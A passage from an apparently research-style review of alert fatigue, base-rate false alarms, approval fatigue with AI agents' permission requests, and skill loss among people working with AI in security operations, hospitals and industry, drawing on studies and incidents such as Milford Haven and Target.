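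Both kinds of false verdict had similar effects. The odds of a correct answer were 0.53 times those of people working alone for one kind of error and 0.60 times for the other. This would make sense if people trust a verdict according to how often it is right. Half of the emails in this experiment were fraudulent, and both verdicts were right 80% of the time, whereas Bono's analysts knew that "harmless" was the more reliable verdict. Most alerts in real triage are false alarms, so a "harmless" verdict is usually right and novices may learn to trust it more. The experiment was too short to test this, and participants never found out whether their answers were correct.

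Rajhans (2026) reports in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* that novices sometimes uncritically accepted the plain-language reasons an AI system gave for its alert verdicts. The study had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, and gives no separate figures for novices or for cases where the system wrongly called an alert harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a larger experiment, with 25 students and 15 practitioners, as future work. Thurner and colleagues also call for a comparison of junior and senior analysts working with and without a language model under time pressure. Nobody appears to have repeated Bono's trial with novice operators.

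## How false alarms weaken response in hospitals, control rooms and SOCs

About one in eight of the reported emails in Bono's phishing trial was malicious. Real attacks are far rarer among the events that a SOC's detection rules examine, so even a very accurate rule raises mostly false alarms. People who deal with such alarms every day may start responding to them late or not at all. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from hospitals and industrial plants.

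### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation's detection rules examine 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are real attacks. The rules raise an alert for 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless events. On average, they catch 9.9 attacks a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 100 is real.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

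where b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks that trigger an alert, and f is the share of harmless events that do. Here b is 0.0001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.01.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy alone and ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and a single security officer, who probably had other duties too. The site's computers wrote a million log records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if the detector flagged all 20, two-thirds of its alarms would be real only if it flagged just 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

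Catching more attacks hardly changes this result. In the example with 100,000 events, a rule that caught all ten attacks would still leave the share of alerts that are real at about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%. But a rule strict enough to filter out most harmless events will usually miss some attacks as well.

Axelsson believed that if only a low share of alarms were real, the officer would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. This was an opinion, and the paper's figures for intrusions were assumptions. Axelsson adds in a footnote that security specialists had long known that the best time to defeat an ordinary electronic alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

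### Alarms at the bedside

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8% of them false.

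Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, the monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A nurse who had learned to expect nothing serious from this alarm would usually have been right, but would have been wrong about those 12 episodes.

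A few patients produced a large share of the alarms. One, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's readings, set off 45% of the alarms that the researchers checked, so the figure of 88.8% depends heavily on that patient. Another, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, set off 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. This second patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the nurse had left the alarm limit at 130.

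Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours. They called an alarm nonactionable if it was false, or if it was accurate but required neither treatment nor a colleague's advice. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward were nonactionable.

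The researchers then looked at alarms that might signal an emergency and sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. The table gives their modelled response times in minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

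On the ward, the difference came from the longest waits. The median wait for a response was 8.3 minutes after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, slightly shorter than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes in the first group, compared with more than about 18 minutes in the second.

The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse might also have had a good reason to respond slowly, such as knowing that a restless baby kept dislodging a sensor. Bonafide and colleagues therefore say only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern.

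A larger study weakens that explanation. Researchers filmed 38 nurses on a children's medical unit for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. The study's paper, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), found no association between recent nonactionable alarms and response time after accounting for several other influences. Nurses did respond faster to patients who had already had an alarm that required intervention.

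In the same study, nurses with less than a year's experience responded in about half the time their colleagues took. They may have been more anxious to avoid a mistake, or they may not yet have learned how rarely an alarm mattered. If the second explanation is right, a novice operator may answer alerts promptly at first and slow down with practice.

Hospital staff and safety bodies widely accept that alarm fatigue exists, but its extent is uncertain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is a lack of evidence on how strongly alarm load and fatigue are related, and that researchers disagree on how to measure fatigue. It adds that manufacturers deliberately set monitors to be oversensitive. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors.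 In some of these studies, staff switched off the alarms or avoided using them.

### Distrust and overload

Operators may ignore an alarm because they have learned that alarms of that kind are usually false, or because they receive more alarms than they can answer. Learned distrust depends on the share of alarms that are real, while overload depends on the number of alarms and the time available. An operator who receives ten alerts a day, nine of them false, could learn to distrust them without being overloaded, while five hundred alerts a day would overload an operator working alone even if all of them were real.

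Laboratory experiments cited by Bonafide and colleagues support the idea of learned distrust. People quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to respond more slowly, when many were false. Some people answer alarms in proportion to how often they are real, a habit called probability matching. If a tenth of the alarms are real, they answer about a tenth of them. In a SOC where 1 alert in 100 is real and the rules flag almost ten attacks a day, an operator who investigated 1 alert in 100 at random would look into only one attack every ten days.

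Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. In that time, the software showed the clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test, and about 326,000 warnings that a drug might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction.

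Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. Clinicians had an 87.9% chance of rejecting a repeated reminder if they had rejected it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it.

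Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone did not seem to be the cause. Acceptance also did not decline steadily in the months after a new reminder appeared, as it should have if people simply became used to it, but only six new reminders had enough data for this test. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

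The findings on drug warnings are weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these warnings, which left little room for acceptance to fall further. Repeated warnings were associated with lower acceptance, but the association was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. The records also cannot show how many rejections were mistakes, since a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together safely for years.

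Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, but they still accepted only 0.9% of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the nurses may have relied on the warnings more because they had less training in pharmacology.

Other evidence favours overload in some settings and distrust in others. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public health messages in which each extra message a week cut people's odds of remembering the content by 41%. This fits overload, because the number of messages mattered even though they were not false alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which alarm fatigue (AF) rose as the share of false alarms went from 30% to 70%, which fits distrust better.

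People can also ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because staff found them ineffective and did not rely on them. A questionnaire about fatigue would miss this person, so managers who want to know whether operators still respond to alerts have to look at what the operators do.

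### The Milford Haven explosion

Overload was one cause of an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to the investigation report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lightning started a fire that morning in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

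A valve at the outlet of one vessel in the cracking unit was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, which could escape only through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The pipes could not handle so much liquid, and about five hours after the trouble began, one broke and released 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) lists 26 injuries and no deaths, and notes that few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon.

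HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* reports that the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Many of the alarms were probably true, since much of the plant was in trouble, so distrust is not the obvious explanation. The operators had no time to pick out the alarms that would have helped them find out why liquid was building up. The control screens also gave no overview of the process. Marsh recommends that such screens show how much material enters and leaves each part of the plant, which could have revealed that the vessel was filling.

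HSE also found poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for danger, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators a better chance of finding the closed valve.

### What the alarm standards require

The process industries responded with rules about what may become an alarm. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a fourth edition. The International Society of Automation (ISA) standard, ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, covers the whole life of an alarm system, from design to maintenance.

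In this approach, an alarm is a signal that the operator needs to act. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. In a process called rationalisation, a team reviews the alarms one by one. For each alarm, ISA guidance requires the team to specify the threshold that triggers it, the consequence it is meant to prevent, the action the operator should take, and its priority. If the team cannot think of an action, the signal should not be an alarm.

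*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects numerical alarm targets from the standards. In normal running, each operator console should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the correction take effect. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and the system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

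By these measures, the operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. A nurse with two of the San Francisco patients would have heard 2.6 alarms every ten minutes, which falls in the guidance's "poor" category. The 1,010 daily alerts in the security example come to seven every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms and that other workplaces need to adjust them. It gives practical reasons for the targets but cites no trial comparing accident rates with and without them.

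A written response could be especially useful to novices. In the hospital example, a rationalisation team would have had to decide in advance what to do about an unusual remote login. The alert might then have come with an instruction to phone the supplier and disable the account if nobody could confirm the work, so the generalist would not have had to think of the call alone at 2.40 a.m.

But the method is harder to apply to security than to a refinery. Engineers can work out the pressure at which a vessel becomes dangerous, but a SOC faces attackers who can deliberately behave like a supplier doing maintenance. It therefore cannot drop every type of alert that usually turns out to be harmless.

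### Trials with fewer alarms

Hospitals have tested several ways to cut alarms. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose software used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital's software sorted warnings into tiers, blocking the most dangerous combinations, interrupting the prescriber for moderate ones, and showing the least serious as information only. The other hospital's software interrupted the prescriber in the same way for every combination.

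Prescribers accepted 29% of the interrupting warnings at the hospital with tiered warnings and 10% at the other. For the most severe drug combinations, they accepted 100% and 34%. The 100% is weak evidence about attention, because the software did not let prescribers continue with both drugs. The moderate warnings are better evidence, and prescribers again accepted 29% and 10% of these. The researchers did not assign the software at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of this gap.

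Boston Medical Center reduced heart-monitor alarms on one cardiology ward, as Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*. Many of the alarms had been low-level warnings that stopped by themselves, so nurses could safely wait for them to end. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits and turned the remaining warnings into alarms that kept sounding until a nurse dealt with them. Audible alarms fell 89%, from an average of 87,823 a week to 9,967.

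The researchers found no harm from missed heart problems during the pilot. However, the pilot lasted only six weeks on one ward, and such harm is rare enough that a short pilot could easily miss an increase. The alarm count shows that the ward became quieter, but it does not by itself show that nurses answered emergencies sooner.

Removing irrelevant alarms doesn't necessarily restore people's trust in the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug warnings. Its pharmacists still rejected 86% of the remaining warnings, down from 93% before the change. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered warnings, required explanations for rejecting severe ones, and machine-learning filters have each proved feasible at single sites.

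An easier first step is to find the few sources that produce most of the needless alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre calls alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily "bad actors" and recommends dealing with them first in most cases. Adjusting the monitors of the two San Francisco patients with the most alarms would have removed thousands of alarms without changing how the other 459 were monitored. A SOC can likewise adjust a rule that keeps firing on the same backup program, provided someone checks that the program is what triggers it.

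### Alerts in security operations

The best-known study of false alarms in SOCs is *99% False Positives* (2022), for which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% reflects practitioners' impressions and is not a measurement. Many of the alarms practitioners complained about were what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly detected what it was meant to detect, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. These resemble the heart-rhythm alarms that were true but needed no treatment.

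A better detector can reduce mistakes about what happened, but recognising a benign trigger takes the kind of local knowledge that the analysts in Banstola and colleagues' university SOC had. A novice without that knowledge has to either pass such alerts on or start closing them because colleagues do.

A correct alert did not stop the theft of card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013. The intruders first got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor, much like the possible intruder in the hospital example. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014), a FireEye detection tool flagged the malware on 30 November, before the stolen data began to leave Target's network. Specialists in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no effective action.

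The thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. Target later said that its team had looked at the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". That statement describes a wrong judgement, although people often cite the case as an example of alarm fatigue, and the SOC did handle a great many alerts. Public accounts don't show whether earlier false alarms caused that judgement or whether the team misunderstood a fairly general malware warning.

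Recent counts of alerts differ widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by the security company Vectra AI, SOCs received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and analysts could not deal with 67% of them. A 2025 survey by Prophet Security found an average of 960 a day, of which 40% were never investigated. Both companies sell products that reduce this work, and both relied on self-reported figures. Tools also group alerts differently, so one may combine fifty related events into a single notice while another sends fifty. The surveys are better evidence that many alerts go unaddressed than of how many a typical SOC receives.

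Adding an explanation to each alert may not help. Hahn and colleagues cite a study in which analysts made little use of a SOC tool that explained its AI's results, and the tool did not make them more accurate. They also cite research showing that general-purpose explanations often fail analysts who have many alerts and little time.

### What an assistant does to the queue

An assistant or agent that sorts alerts can reduce both distrust and overload. Suppose it removes 95% of the false alerts in the earlier example and passes on 95% of the real ones. About 50 of the 1,000 or so false alerts remain, along with 9.4 of the 9.9 real ones, so about 1 alert in 6 is real instead of 1 in 100.

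The filter also increases the number of missed attacks. The detection rules already missed 0.1 a day, and the filter discards another 0.5, which raises the monthly total from 3 to about 18. Nobody is likely to find the discarded attacks by looking through the filtered-out alerts, because only about 1 in 1,900 of those alerts is real.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well people handle each queue. Let a₁ be the share of flagged attacks that the operator recognises in the full queue, and a₂ the share in the filtered one. The operator catches more attacks with the filter if

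0.95 × a₂ > a₁.

An operator who recognised 80% of the attacks in the full queue would have to recognise more than 84% of those in the filtered queue to catch more attacks. Someone with too little time could easily improve by that much. Banstola and colleagues estimated that handling a routine ticket by hand takes eight minutes. At that rate, one person can investigate 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift. Sixty alerts chosen at random from the full queue would contain about 0.6 attacks. The filtered queue has 59 alerts, so the same person could investigate all of them, including the 9.4 attacks that reached it.

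Analysts don't choose alerts at random, so the real gain would be smaller. The assumed accuracy is also generous, since the agent in *SIR-Bench* forwarded 97% of attacks but removed only 73% of harmless cases. At those rates, about 276 alerts a day would remain in the queue, and 1 in 29 would be real. That is far fewer than 1,010, but still over four times as many as one person could investigate.

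A SOC with enough trained people to read the full queue properly has less to gain from the filter and more to lose. The missed attacks, which average 0.5 a day, may also repeatedly be of the same kind. If the assistant always mistakes the use of a stolen supplier password for maintenance, for example, it will hide every such attack. The phishing trial suggests that showing operators the discarded alerts with their "harmless" labels would recover only some of the missed attacks.

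If filtering leaves a queue in which 1 alert in 6 is real, operators have more reason to take each alert seriously, and the laboratory findings suggest they would respond more often. But they might also come to trust the filter too much. The hospital studies cannot show which effect would be stronger, because their remedies mostly changed fixed limits and tiers rather than adding an AI system that judged each case.

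### Approval requests as a new stream of alarms

An agent that needs permission to act creates another queue. Suppose it investigates the 59 alerts in the filtered queue and asks for approval three times per alert, for instance before searching a mailbox, isolating a machine or closing a ticket. The operator must then answer about 180 requests a day. If 1 request in 100 is wrong, an operator who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and let through about two bad actions a day.

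The arithmetic is the same for approval requests as for alerts, but operators who see many sound requests learn to click "approve", rather than to do nothing as they would after many false alarms. Reading 180 requests carefully at one minute each would take three hours, and an operator under pressure could save nearly all of that time by approving them without reading.

Attackers already exploit this habit in a simpler system, login approval by phone. In September 2022, an intruder with an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. By Uber's account, the contractor refused the requests at first but eventually accepted one, which let the intruder in. No AI was involved, and the contractor's reasons are not public, but the case shows that a person who refuses a bad request several times may still approve it later.

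Some newer evidence comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company saw approval fatigue as a problem and introduced a mode in which software makes some of the decisions. The figure alone does not prove that users were careless, since the requests they approved may have been sound.

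Programmers deciding whether an agent may edit a file also differ from novices deciding whether it may isolate a hospital workstation. A programmer usually understands the command and can often undo a bad edit. A novice may be unable to judge the request even after reading it, and in that case fatigue further weakens an already weak check. There still seem to be no direct measurements of how security operators respond to a long series of approval requests from an agent.

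The way an agent asks for permission could make the problem worse. In the hospital, it might ask the generalist to let it search the login records, then the malware records, then the records of each of ten other workstations. The thirteenth request, in the same box with the same button, might be to disable the account that the medication supplier uses for urgent repairs. If the agent could run read-only searches without asking, the generalist would see only that last request and would be more likely to read it.

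## How skills fade or never form

Someone who approves an agent's important requests must be able to recognise a bad one, and working with AI may weaken that ability in three ways. Experts can lose skills they no longer practise because the assistant does the work. Novices who rely on an assistant from the start may never develop those skills. An organisation may also stop hiring juniors because an assistant can do their tasks, and find years later that it has nobody to promote.

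### The practice that automation removes

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the classic argument, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. Because something has usually gone wrong by then, operators need more skill than they would for routine work, but automation has taken over the routine work that would have given them practice.

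An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that this fine control deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop it only by applying it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge therefore expected classroom teaching without practice to achieve little. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would lack that experience.

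In a SOC, an assistant might handle the routine logins and leave people the few it cannot explain. A senior analyst who has read only summaries for two years would have to interpret raw logs when the assistant fails. Calling a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has kept in practice. Even a practised expert needs time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

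Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and examples, not on a new experiment. The automatic plant controllers it discusses also differ from a language model, which can explain a log line on request. An operator could learn from those explanations or rely on them instead of learning.

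### Colonoscopies without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI. The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps (growths in the bowel) in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

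The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) examined without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

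The centres also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so they had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection. Busy endoscopists may have spent less time inspecting the bowel, which they do while withdrawing the instrument, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times.

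The mix of patients also changed. More were men, which should have raised detection, but their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over or under 60, but that adjustment misses age differences within each age group. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

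Even with the software on, detection in the second period was only 25.3%. If AI normally helps endoscopists find adenomas, the rate should have been above the original 28.4%, so something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their endoscopists had already become worse at working without it. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

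Five of the 19 endoscopists account for much of the decline. The rate for these five, the women in the group, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the five had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate in the second period would have been about 26%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates may have fallen most at the centres where they were initially highest because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why the average fell at all four.

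Even if AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost their skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without the software, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. A change in attention might reverse much faster than a loss of knowledge.

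### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using similar software. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations.

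| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group averaged 36.3% in the last phase, but its three members with the lowest initial rates did 25 or fewer examinations each in that phase, which raised the average. Almost all of the group's apparent improvement over its starting point disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between endoscopists.

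The trial does not rule out some loss of skill. Detection could have fallen by about 5 percentage points in either group, based on a rough conversion of the trial's confidence intervals. The inexperienced group was also 17 months further into the study by then, on average, and ordinary practice over that time might have hidden a loss.

The two studies also addressed different questions. In Poland, endoscopists switched between working with and without AI, while in Norway they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over so long a period.

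Sánchez considers the Polish result an early signal and found no other direct study of skill after exposure to medical AI, but that review does not include the Norwegian trial. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Two colonoscopy studies with different results are a weak basis for predicting what will happen to security analysts.

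### Two weeks without practice

Experiments in process control show more clearly that an unused skill can fade, though the participants were beginners who had just learned it. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The students trained for two hours and had to reach a minimum output without a manual. They tried again two weeks later.

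A quarter of the students had no refresher in between. The others had one of three half-hour refreshers a week after training. Some practised the start-up four times with the manual. Others did it once as a test, without help. The rest did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant.

Frank and Kluge ran the experiment with three versions of the task. In one, the steps always came in the same order. In another, the later steps depended on the plant's temperature. In the third, students had to carry out two sequences at once. The table gives the average output in litres.

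| Version of the task | After training (group with no refresher) | Two weeks later, no refresher | Two weeks later, exercises | Two weeks later, one test | Two weeks later, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 337 | 83 | 113 | 135 | 207 |
| Steps depend on conditions | 396 | 19 | 1 | 160 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 157 | 159 | 294 |

These figures exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the initial figure is each student's best of four attempts, while the later ones come from a first attempt. But this difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 396 litres to 19. Students also had only three or four minutes to start the plant, so a moment's hesitation could ruin the result.

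Practice usually worked best. On the fixed-order task, students who had practised made about half as many mistakes as those with no refresher. The task with two sequences was the only one on which practice led to significantly more output than a test. Students who practised had four runs and the tested group had one, so the advantage may come from repetition rather than the kind of refresher.

An analyst responding to an attack decides what to do next from what the last search found, so the work is most like the version of the task in which the steps depended on conditions. On that version, even students who had practised produced less than a third as much as they had after training. The refreshers together did not significantly improve output on it, although tested students did much better than those who had only done exercises. *What should I do now?* reports promising results from two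 field studies of short refreshers in the chemical industry, with 24 and 45 participants. It also notes that the industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that people keep what they have learned but lose quick access to it when they do not use it. If so, a refresher can restore an expert's access to old knowledge, but a novice who never acquired that knowledge would need to be taught from the beginning.

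### Programmers learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less when an AI assistant helps them. They asked programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the required code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The main analysis covers 52 people, although *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of research on AI and learning, lists the study as having 64.

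The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check an assistant's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people worked and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns. Three of the patterns had average quiz scores below 40%. People in these three either had the assistant write all the code, started with a question or two and gradually handed everything over, or kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors.

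People who followed the other three patterns averaged scores of 65% or more. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Three asked for code and an explanation together, and two generated the code first and then questioned the assistant until they understood it. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, yet they were faster than everyone except those who delegated all the work.

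This suggests that a novice operator learns more by asking why a login is suspicious than by asking whether to close the alert. But the researchers did not assign people to these patterns, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested or more capable to begin with. Only two to four people followed some of the patterns. A trial that assigned novices to different ways of asking could test whether the method itself helps. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later.

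Shen and Tamkin worked with Anthropic, which sells AI tools for programmers, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the unfavourable result. The study's short task is a more important limitation. A programmer who used the library every day for months might learn it even with an assistant, or might never need to learn it.

### A tutor that gave hints

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger trial in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students practised problems in one of three groups. The first had only their books and notes, the second could also use a GPT-4 chatbot that would answer any question, and the third had a tutor based on the same model but instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

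During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher, and those with the tutor 127% higher, than students with only books and notes. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so its design avoided most of the harm, but their much higher practice scores did not lead to higher exam scores.

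The tutor gave hints rather than answers, but teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. The trial therefore supports the design as a whole and cannot show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, so novices' own reports may be a poor measure of whether an assistant is teaching them.

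A hospital cannot simply copy this tutor, because an assistant that replies only with hints could delay an urgent decision, such as whether the generalist should isolate a workstation at 2.40 a.m. The same assistant could give hints on old alerts during a quiet hour, when a wrong answer does no harm.

No comparable trial seems to exist in security training. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, some beginners used AI to solve puzzles beyond their previous knowledge, but nobody later tested those beginners without AI. Microsoft's trials measured the immediate gain from Copilot and also did not test whether people had learned anything lasting.

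### The case that assistants teach

A novice working alone may learn little even without an assistant. A programmer who makes a mistake usually gets an error message and can learn by fixing it, but an operator who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. Without feedback, handling thousands of alerts could just make the operator faster at repeating the same mistakes. An assistant can at least explain what a command does or why an unfamiliar login matters when no senior colleague is awake.

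There is some evidence that people can learn a skill with AI and keep it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with polyp-detection software to others trained conventionally. Those trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies. The study used past records of only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have produced the result.

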